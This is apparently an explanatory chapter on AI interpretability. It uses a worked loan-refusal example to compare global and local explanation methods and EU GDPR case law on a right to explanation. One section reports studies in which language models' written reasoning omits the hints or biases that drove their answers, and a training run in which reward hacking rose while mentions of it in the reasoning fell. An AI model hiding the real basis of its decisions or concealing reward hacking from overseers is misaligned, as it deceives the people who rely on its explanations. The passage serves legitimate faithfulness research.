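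The letter about dependence on credit is close to what Gyevnar and colleagues, following Miller, call a justification, which gives a reason for thinking a decision is good without necessarily describing how the decision was made. In their example, a self-driving car might justify stopping for a pedestrian as lawful and safe. That may be true, and it may be all a passenger wants to know, but an engineer can't use it to find out whether the car detected the pedestrian.

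The lender can't distinguish these qualities by surveying customers. If it asked applicants whether they found its letters clear and convincing, they might well rate the letter about dependence on credit highest. To test faithfulness, the lender has to compare the explanation with what the model does, for example by changing Ana's district and scoring her again.

### A very large tree and a very long sum

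A decision tree with 500 leaves, or possible outcomes, has 499 yes-or-no questions. Nobody will keep all of them in mind, so the model as a whole is not interpretable in any useful sense. But if the tree is well balanced, it reaches any single decision in at most nine questions, since nine yes-or-no answers allow 512 combinations. A lender using the tree could print those questions and answers in a letter, which would be a faithful account of how the tree reached its decision.

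Rudin likewise observes that logical models in general can be large while each explanation stays small. But a badly balanced tree can have a much longer route to some of its endings, and a route can include questions that made no difference. If the first question is about district and Ana would have been refused on either branch, her district will appear in the letter even though moving house would not have helped. The tree may also be bigger than necessary. Rudin notes that common training methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

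A linear model with 10,000 inputs has a simple form, because it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An analyst can look up any weight and say exactly how much that input contributed to a score, but can't take in all 10,000 contributions together. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

The usual remedy is to report only the largest contributions, which can mislead even if every number is right. Suppose ten inputs each take one point off a score and the other 9,990 each take off a hundredth of a point. The ten account for 10 points and the rest for almost 100. A letter listing the "ten main reasons" would be what Markus and colleagues call sound, but it would leave out about nine-tenths of the points lost. How serious this is depends on the data. In a spam filter with one input for each of 10,000 words, a short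 email might contain only 80 of them, so all the other terms are zero and a person could check the sum by hand.

### A language model that states its own reasons

Some organisations might give Ana's application to a large language model and ask for a decision with reasons. Many such models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The result reads like a perfect explanation because it is in plain language, concerns the case at hand and costs almost nothing.

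A model's written reasoning is itself an output, so reading it is different from reading the calculations that produced it. The reasoning can influence the answer, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes, but other influences may never appear in the text. Unlike most accounts of a model, written reasoning comes from the model itself instead of a separate method, and researchers have to test whether it is faithful.

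Most tests use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and, where the hint changed the model's choice, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the model's choice in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

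A separate keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which an applicant is more likely to see. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because Young also found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Planted hints are artificial, and a lender's data would not contain them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that arise in realistic decisions. They gave seven language models the role of a loan officer, a recruiter or an admissions officer. Another model proposed features of the applications that might affect the decisions, and software then produced pairs of applications meant to differ in only one such feature. The researchers counted a feature as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions by a statistically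 significant amount and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

In 2,500 pairs of loan applications, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve 3.7 percentage points more applicants, or about 90 people. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable for one version of the applicant and outweighed by good credit for the other. Both explanations are persuasive, and someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

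The same study found that two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, though their outputs did not disclose this. When the researchers instructed a model to follow a hidden bias, the study's method detected 85% of the cases and missed the rest. The method can also be misled, because the edited applications may differ in more than the intended feature. For about a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, though the result on religion is much firmer.

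Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the main reply to the hint studies in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a large model. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. The answer then changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the text had influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

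They also had models of three to eight billion parameters answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden metadata or marks beside the right option.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is fair, and it weakens any claim that stated reasoning is worthless. It helps Ana less, because she gets only one letter. A model that mentioned the decisive fact in only 13% of its attempts would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but only a 13% chance of mentioning it in her letter. An explanation that omits the decisive fact also misleads her in much the same way as a false one. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

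How well a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as it may in a long calculation, and that models sometimes keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. A decision on a short loan application probably doesn't need much written reasoning, so any reasoning the model gives for it is less likely to be faithful.

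Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety and security for that model. The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) estimates what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, which concerns reward hacking in a small training run. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task as intended. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

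This was one small run that did not feed into any product. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause. A lender that trained a model to give reasons customers or inspectors liked would be applying similar pressure, and could end up with reasons that sounded better but revealed less about its decisions.

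If Ana's lender did use a language model, it could learn more about the role of her address by submitting her application several times, changing only the district. This would take a few minutes and would not rely on the model's own explanation.

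## Global and local interpretability: the whole model and the single decision

A global account describes the whole model, and a local account describes one decision. People can get either by reading the model or from a separate method. If Ana's lender resubmits her application with a different district, it learns how the model treats her, but not how it treats everybody else. A correct account of how the model treats applicants on average, however, may be no use to Ana.

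### Choosing the region

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give both words an exact meaning. They treat an explanation as a simpler model, T, that imitates the original model, f, on some region A of the possible inputs. The error L(T, f, A) measures how badly T imitates f on that region, and Ω(T) measures how complicated T is, for instance by counting its rules. T is an explanation of f on A if it meets two conditions:

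- L(T, f, A) is at most ε, a small tolerance, above the lowest error that any candidate can reach.
- Ω(T) is no higher than a fixed limit, κ.

For a global explanation, A is the whole region where people intend to use the model. For a local explanation, A is the ball of all inputs at a distance of r or less from one input x*.

In the lending model, we can measure the distance between two applicants as the number of facts on which they differ. A ball of radius 1 around Ana contains Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in one fact, and a ball of radius 3 contains all eight possible applicants. Someone has to choose the radius, and as the radius grows, a local explanation turns into a global one.

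The choice can change the explanation a lot. Suppose the lender accepts only weighted sums as explanations. Within radius 1 of Ana, the best weighted sum matches the model exactly:

80 + 20S − 20H − 40D

Over all eight applicants, the best fit (by least squares) is:

50 + 20S − 20D

A long credit history takes 20 points off Ana's score in the local formula and doesn't appear in the global one. The global formula is wrong by 10 points for every applicant, and with a pass mark of 60 it gets two of the eight decisions wrong. The local formula is right for Ana and her neighbours but fails for applicants who differ more from her. If none of the three facts is true of an applicant, it gives 80 points, and so a loan, when the real score is 40.

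The formal definition only compares a candidate explanation with its rivals, so the best weighted sum counts as a global explanation even though it is never right. A lender or regulator who used the definition would have to add a maximum allowed error. The definition also covers only explanations that are models. Other explanations are statements about a model, and they count as local if they concern one input.

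### Average effects and what they hide

Partial dependence is a common global method. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, set out how it works. To see the effect of credit history, an analyst takes a set of n applicants, sets H to 0 for all of them, leaves their other facts alone and averages the model's scores. The analyst then does the same with H set to 1. As a formula, for each value h:

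PD(h) = (1/n) × [f(S₁, h, D₁) + … + f(Sₙ, h, Dₙ)]

An individual curve shows how one applicant's score changes. The partial dependence chart is the average of all applicants' curves.

Suppose S, H and D are independent and each is 1 for half of all applicants. The eight possible kinds of applicant are then equally common, and the average score is 50.

| Fact | Average score if false | Average score if true | Ana's score if false | Ana's score if true |
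|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job (S) | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Long credit history (H) | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Lives in the district (D) | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

The global chart for credit history is flat because a long history adds 20 points outside the district and subtracts 20 inside it, and the two effects cancel. A manager who saw only this chart would conclude that credit history doesn't matter, but Ana would have got the loan without her long history.

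The cause is an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on another. A feature has no interactions if the model can be written as a function of that feature plus a function of all the others. In the lending model, H and D interact because the formula, 40 + 20S + 20H(1 − 2D), multiplies H by a term that contains D. Herbinger and colleagues find the same problem in a model of bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days, and the average curve hides the difference. They also point out that averaging can hide a bias that a model has learned from its data, even when explanations of single cases would reveal it.

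The manager could use the H-statistic, a standard measure of interaction, as a warning. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from a feature's interactions with the other features. For credit history it is one third, although Herbinger and colleagues note that there is no agreed threshold for a high value.

A better remedy is to split the applicants into groups and draw a chart for each. *REPID* (2022) describes these groups as a compromise between local and global explanation, and other authors call the results regional or cohort explanations. In the formal definition, A is the group. Herbinger and colleagues' method searches for the split that makes the individual curves within each group as similar as possible. For the lending model, that split is by district. One chart then rises by 20 points and the other falls by 20, and each is accurate for every applicant in its group.

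*Effector* (2024) describes a software package that reports how far the individual curves differ from the average and how much of the variation in the model's output an explanation reproduces. For the lending model, the three average charts reproduce two thirds of that variation, and the charts split by district reproduce all of it. But real models can have hundreds of features, and few people will study hundreds of charts, let alone several versions of each.

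Partial dependence has another weakness when features are correlated. If hardly anyone in the district had a long credit history, the analyst would still give everybody there a long one and average the results, so the chart would depend partly on combinations of features that few real applicants have. Accumulated local effects, a related method, avoids most of this problem by measuring the effect of small changes in a feature among applicants whose actual values are similar.

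### Explaining Ana's score

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around one case. It creates many altered copies of Ana's application, asks the original model to score each one, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where π stands for the weights and L is the weighted error. The weights do the job of the ball's radius. If they fall off steeply, LIME will report that Ana's credit history cost her about 20 points. If they are nearly equal, it will report that her history cost her almost nothing. Beaudouin and colleagues call methods of this kind an "educated guess" about what happens inside a model, with no guarantee that the explanation is correct.

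Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. Here they divide the gap between Ana's score of 40 and the average of 50 among her three facts. The method needs a number v(W) for every set of facts W, which is the average score when those facts are fixed at Ana's values and the others vary:

| Facts fixed at Ana's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
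| Job | 60 |
| History | 50 |
| District | 40 |
| Job and history | 60 |
| Job and district | 50 |
| History and district | 30 |
| All three | 40 |

The three facts can be fixed one after another in six possible orders, and a fact's Shapley value is its average effect over all six. Ana's job always adds 10. Her history changes nothing in the three orders where it comes before the district and subtracts 10 in the three where it comes after, so its value is −5. The district subtracts 10 if it comes before history and 20 if it comes after, so its value is −15. The three values add up to the gap of −10.

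For a model with p features, the general formula for feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p!] × [v(W ∪ {j}) − v(W)]

The sum runs over every set W that does not contain j, |W| is the number of features in W, and the fraction is how often W comes first.

Ana could easily misread these numbers. A value of −5 makes her credit history look minor, but without it she would have scored 20 points more and got the loan. The Shapley value is smaller because it is measured against the average applicant and splits the interaction between history and district evenly. The average is also the wrong comparison for her purposes. She is 10 points below it but 20 below the pass mark, which Shapley values for the score don't take into account.

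Analysts often combine local values into a global explanation. Across the eight applicants, the Shapley value of credit history is +5 for half and −5 for the other half, so a plain average is zero again. Averaging the absolute values gives 10 for job, 10 for district and 5 for credit history. An analyst would then know that credit history matters, but not whom it helps.

### True letters that leave out the district

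A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions. A strong counterfactual makes the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision, while a weak counterfactual is any input that gets the other decision. Practical software mostly searches for a nearby input without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

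Ana has two strong counterfactuals, because changing either her credit history or her district would have got her approved. The lender can choose which to send. "You would have been approved with a short credit history" is true and involves the smallest possible change, but it doesn't mention the district.

The lender could write to everyone it refuses in the district in the same way:

| Refused applicant in the district | A true letter |
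|---|---|
| No steady job, short history | You would have been approved with a steady job. |
| No steady job, long history | You would have been approved with a steady job and a short credit history. |
| Steady job, long history (Ana) | You would have been approved with a short credit history. |

Every letter is true and none mentions the district, yet the lender approves 25% of applicants inside the district and 75% of those outside it. Nobody could work this out even from all the letters together, because comparing the rates also requires information about applicants from outside the district and people the lender approved.

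A rule requiring the lender to state the smallest change that would get an applicant the loan would alter one of the three letters. An applicant with no steady job and a long history needs two changes to get the loan while living in the district, but could also get it by changing only the address. The lender would have to tell this applicant about the district, but would still not have to tell Ana.

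Beaudouin and colleagues think counterfactuals help people most when they concern something a person can control. Ana can't shorten her credit history, so the counterfactual in her letter is less helpful to her. Beaudouin and colleagues add that a counterfactual about something a person can't change, such as sex, can still reveal discrimination. The counterfactual that most helps an applicant may therefore differ from the one that would lead someone to object to the decision.

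Another form of local explanation gives the facts that were enough for the decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a sufficient reason as a set of features that fixes the outcome whatever values the other features take. Ana's smallest sufficient reason is her long history and her district, since the model refuses everyone with both. No single feature is enough, and neither is any other pair. A lender that had to give Ana a minimal sufficient reason would therefore have to mention her district.

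### Timing, method and system

The difference between global and local is easy to confuse with the difference between before and after a decision. Beaudouin and colleagues write that local explainability is also known as "post hoc" explainability. But a partial dependence chart is post-hoc in the sense that a separate method produces it after training, and it is global. The printed route through a readable decision tree is local and needs no separate method. "Post hoc" can also mean "after the decision", and then all four combinations are possible:

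| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The lender publishes its formula | An inspector studies the formula behind last year's refusals |
| Local | A website calculates Ana's score before she applies | The lender explains Ana's refusal |

According to Beaudouin and colleagues, some practitioners use "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole model and "explainability" for explaining one decision to an end user. This adds to the confusion because it ties each word to both a scope and an audience, although an expert may well want to examine a single decision.

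Global and local accounts can each cover the model alone or include the system and procedure around it. For example, an account of the model alone can explain why Ana scored 40, but not why 40 was too low.

Beaudouin and colleagues use "global explanation" broadly, to include a document like a car's user manual that describes an AI system's purpose, data and performance. Like a model card, such a manual documents the system but doesn't describe how inputs lead to outputs, so it is not a global explanation in Fossemò and colleagues' sense.

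### What an explanation reveals about other cases

People usually want to draw conclusions from a local explanation. If the model used income, for example, Ana might assume that she would also get the loan with a short history and a slightly lower income. Günther and colleagues investigate when a local explanation supports any such conclusion.

A person who receives a lender's decision and an explanation of it starts with a class of models that the lender might be using. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Under this definition, an explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining models could predict for a random sample of other inputs more than the decision alone does.

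A lender could use any of 256 rules to approve or refuse the eight possible applicants. Ana's refusal leaves 128 of them, and her counterfactual letter leaves 64, because it reveals the outcome for one other applicant. She learns something from the letter, but not much. Four of the 64 remaining rules ignore the district, and Ana can't rule out that her lender uses one of them.

Real models often have inputs such as income, with too many possible values to list. The outcome at one other point then says almost nothing about the rest. Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods:

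| Local explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the output changes with each input) | Any differentiable function | The gradient has a known limit and can't change too fast |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| A rule that holds in most nearby cases | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
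| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Strong counterfactual | (informative for all these classes) | Always, since every closer input gets the original decision |

The proofs rely on the flexibility of complicated models. A deep enough tree can isolate a tiny region around each of the other applicants in a sample and give it any prediction, then adjust its predictions elsewhere to keep Ana's Shapley values the same. Ana can therefore get the same score and explanation whatever the model predicts for those applicants.

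Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Analysts nevertheless often average many Shapley values to understand a whole model.

This standard is demanding because it concerns what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who has seen a thousand consistent explanations may reasonably think some models more likely than others, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can help people find bugs or explore data, but they object to relying on them in high-stakes settings.

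Their remedy is to give the recipient information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. This would help in simple cases, but an explanation counts as "informative" however little it reveals. An engineer could rewrite the payment-fraud model as one enormous tree with at most 1,500 levels, one for each test the model applies to a transaction. Shapley values for the model would therefore be informative to anyone who knew that limit, but because the limit is so loose, they would probably reveal very little.

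### Why the global question can be easier to compute

Bassan and colleagues show that explaining one decision can take more work than explaining a whole model when the explanations are sufficient reasons that allow some exceptions. The local task is to find a small set of facts about Ana such that most applicants who share them get the same decision she did. The global task is to find one set of features that works well on average when each applicant in turn takes Ana's place.

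Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, call these shares local and global relevance. For the lending model they are:

| Features in the set | Applicants matching Ana on them who get her decision | Average over all eight applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Job | 25% | 62.5% |
| History | 50% | 50% |
| District | 75% | 62.5% |
| Job and history | 50% | 75% |
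| Job and district | 50% | 75% |
| History and district | 100% | 75% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global average, a property that makes the search much easier. Adding a feature can lower Ana's figure, though, because her steady job makes a refusal less likely.

A simple search starts with all the features and drops one at a time, as long as the figure stays above a threshold. In the global case, the search can stop once it can't drop any single feature, because dropping several would not work either. In the local case, dropping several features can work even when dropping one does not. With a threshold of 70%, for example, job and district together are not enough to explain Ana's refusal, but the district alone is. A local search may therefore have to check many combinations of features, and the number of possible combinations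 doubles with every extra feature.

For decision trees, finding a local set from which nothing can be dropped is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The global version can be solved quickly if features are independent. The same contrast holds for neural networks and large collections of trees when the averages come from a fixed dataset. Bassan and colleagues also show that, if the features are also independent, a quick method can get reasonably close to the smallest possible global set. No quick method can guarantee this for a local set, even with a single data point.

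The global result is less helpful for understanding a model than it sounds. It lists features, so it might include the district without showing whether living there helps or hurts an applicant. It also describes an average. History and district fully determine the decision in Ana's case, but across all applicants they do no better than any other pair of features.

Koriche and Bounia add that when there are many features, a fixed dataset covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. They also show that a search that adds the best feature at each step can miss interactions. In the lending model, such a search would never start with credit history, because that feature contributes nothing on its own. Their method instead queries the model directly to look for combinations. On nine public datasets, it found the best possible set of features in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the step-by-step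 search. It was far slower, taking up to 41 minutes for a run that the simpler search finished in less than a second. It also assumes that features are independent, which is not true of real applicants' finances.

In one of the datasets, which concerned credit, the three yes-or-no facts that best explained a neural network's predictions were about the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan and the applicant's savings. A bank could correctly call these the three features that best explain its model, but two applicants who agreed on all three would still get different predictions about 25% of the time.

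### One prompt and the whole language model

People can type almost anything into a general-purpose language model, so its whole input region is hard to define. Researchers therefore mostly explain what happens on one prompt, or on a chosen set of prompts.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trace the way a language model processes a single prompt. They train a substitute for part of the model, whose components are easier for people to interpret. The largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. To study one prompt more exactly, they correct the substitute's errors on that prompt and hold some of its calculations fixed. Its outputs then match the original's exactly, and the researchers can graph which components influenced which.

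In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through components for their first letters, to the answer "DAG". The graph didn't show why the model attended to those words, because attention was one of the calculations the researchers had fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. This makes the graph local in almost exactly the formal sense. Since matching outputs don't prove that the substitute and the original work in the same way, the researchers also change components and find that the original mostly responds as the graph predicts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly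 warns that the measures of influence in its own graphs depend on the prompt and may not hold more generally.

The substitute also has fixed connections that apply to every prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call global weights. These are often harder to interpret than a graph for one prompt, because many of them interfere with one another. The team still used them to give a global account of one narrow skill, how the model adds small numbers.

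In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested how far an explanation of one prompt applies to similar prompts. The model's task was to read a sentence about two people and work out which of them receives something. They wrote 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence patterns, with the names in two orders. For each of three small models, they traced every prompt the model answered correctly.

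None of the models used a single mechanism for the whole task. In GPT-2 Small, the mechanism depended mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, on the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither explained the differences well. However, the mechanisms for different prompts fell into families, and Franco and colleagues propose explaining one typical member of each.

Researchers can also give a global account of what a language model decides without tracing its internal workings. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* for models that judge whether a text is harmful. They first explained single verdicts, for example that a question was harmful because it asked about making a weapon, even though it was about a video game. They then merged similar reasons into a short set of rules and checked how often the rules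 gave the same verdict as the model.

The rules matched one model's outputs between 71% and 98% of the time, depending on which of seven datasets was used, and another's between 57% and 97%. A company that tested such rules on only one dataset could therefore badly misjudge how well they describe its model on other data.

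## EU data protection and credit law: "meaningful information about the logic involved"

Ana's lender used her personal data to refuse her, so it has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers rules that people write as well as trained models. Under the GDPR, the lender is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data, and Ana is the data subject.

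### Where the words appear

| Provision | Status | What it gives the data subject |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) | Binding | Information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" |
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Binding | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its envisaged consequences |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Binding | The same information on request |
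| Article 22 | Binding | Protection from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where a contract or consent makes such decisions lawful, a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | Not binding | The same safeguards, and also "an explanation of the decision reached" |

In Article 12, "transparent" appears alongside "concise" and "intelligible" and describes how a controller must present information. This sense is narrower than transparency in the working vocabulary because it doesn't specify what the controller must disclose, and a one-line notice could meet it. Articles 13 and 14 use the word more broadly in the phrase "fair and transparent processing", but what a controller must disclose about an automated decision depends on the words "meaningful information about the logic involved".

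The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71. Article 22(3) has almost the same list of safeguards without it.

Information about the logic is mandatory for decisions that Article 22 covers. These decisions are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Ana's refusal qualifies if the lender applies its pass mark automatically, but it might not if a loan officer really reconsidered her application first.

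The rules are harder to apply when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account of how closely lenders follow SCHUFA's scores. Without this ruling, a refused applicant might have had nobody to ask about the logic behind the score, because the lender might not know it and the agency could reply that it hadn't decided anything.

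### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that it created only a "right to be informed". They distinguished explanations of *system functionality*, such as the types of data a credit-scoring system considers, from explanations of *specific decisions*, such as how the system weighed one applicant's data. This distinction is close to the one between global and local explanations. They argued that the GDPR required only an explanation of system functionality.

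Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), argued that it was misleading to deny that a right to explanation existed, because an explanation of how a system works is still an explanation. They also disputed most of the legal arguments against the right.

| Point | Wachter and colleagues | Selbst and Powles |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 71 | A recital can't create a right that the articles leave out | It still helps to interpret the articles |
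| Drafting history | Parliament proposed a binding right and the final text moved it to a recital, so the omission looks deliberate | Negotiators rejected many proposals, and may have thought other articles already covered this one |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice comes before the decision, so it can describe only the system | Once a controller can explain the system, it can explain a specific decision too |
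| Article 15 | It repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future | People can ask after the decision, so the argument about timing fails |
| The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced | Countries mostly read its similar right as covering only the system | The GDPR added the word "meaningful" and a right to contest decisions |

Selbst and Powles argued in part that most models always give the same output for the same input. Anyone who has the lending formula and Ana's three facts can therefore calculate her score, even before the lender decides. This is correct, but it requires a complete account of the model, and Wachter and colleagues accepted the point for simple models that the controller fully discloses. Most people get only a partial account, such as a chart of average effects, which would suggest to Ana that her credit history made no difference.

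Selbst and Powles recognised that an average may explain a lot to a typical person but nothing to an outlier. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who asks for it. Someone without technical training should learn enough to use her legal rights, for example to work out whether she has a discrimination claim. This argument is better than the one about how models work because it also applies to partial explanations.

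Wachter and colleagues conceded that courts could still establish a right to explanation by interpreting the GDPR's safeguards. SCHUFA did not settle whether this right exists because, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024) noted, its main question concerned Article 22. The CJEU settled the issue in a later case about a phone contract.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) describes the long dispute that followed.

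CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had given CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score.

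The ruling became final, but D&B provided nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused because it thought D&B had already done enough. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data D&B had used to form the factors in its assessment, such as date of birth, address and sex;
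- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as two ages in one bracket might.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check what the company told her.

The information D&B had given her, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good. But she had been refused the contract because profiling had classed her as unable to pay even €10 a month. D&B's account of equal weighting therefore didn't seem to describe the assessment behind the refusal, so she had good reason to want to check it.

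### The mechanism and its result

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the CJEU first compared how the GDPR's language versions express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish emphasise importance. The German and English words can mean both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The CJEU treated all these meanings as complementary, so a controller can't choose the least demanding one.

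The word "logic" also varies between language versions, with the Czech using a word for "procedure" and the Polish one for "principles". The judges concluded that the phrase covers "all relevant information concerning the procedure and principles" by which a controller uses personal data automatically to get a particular result.

The CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. With support from recital 71, it held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This largely supports the reading of Selbst and Powles, who had found the right in the same provision. Wachter and colleagues were correct that a recital can't create a right, but the court used recital 71 only to interpret an article. Since then, the debate has been about what the explanation must contain.

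The CJEU didn't use the words "global" and "local", but its requirements roughly fit them:

| What the CJEU described | Scope | What this could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| How the mechanism works | Mostly global | A long credit history raises scores outside the district and lowers them inside it |
| The result | Local | She scored 40 and needed 60 |
| The procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data | Local, with as much about the model as the case needs | Her long history cost her 20 points because she lives in the district |
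| Which of the person's data the controller used | Local | Her job, credit history and address |
| Possibly, how far different data would have changed the result | Local | She would have scored 60 with a short history, or 80 outside the district |

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that earlier rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required only the overall weights of the factors, which is a global account. That seems unlikely to be enough now that the explanation must also cover the result.

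The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that explanations be faithful. The invented letter telling Ana that her long record suggests she depends on credit would not meet this requirement, even if she found the letter convincing. D&B must explain how its actual profiling reached its result and, if that result differs from the one it gave CK, why they differ.

The CJEU also ruled that a controller can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. An explanation of a payment-fraud decision that listed up to 1,500 yes-or-no tests would fail for this reason. Ana's formula is short enough that it might pass, provided she can read it. The expert in CK's case may therefore have listed too much mathematics and not enough explanation.

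Complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining. Selbst and Powles accepted in 2017 that if a technology can't provide what the law requires, companies can't lawfully use it without changing it. A lender that chooses an opaque model therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

The CJEU's most practical suggestion was that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed with the GDPR in mind in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. On its own, the suggestion would let Ana's lender write only that she would have got the loan with a short credit history. But the lender must also make clear which of her data it used, so it would have to mention her address.

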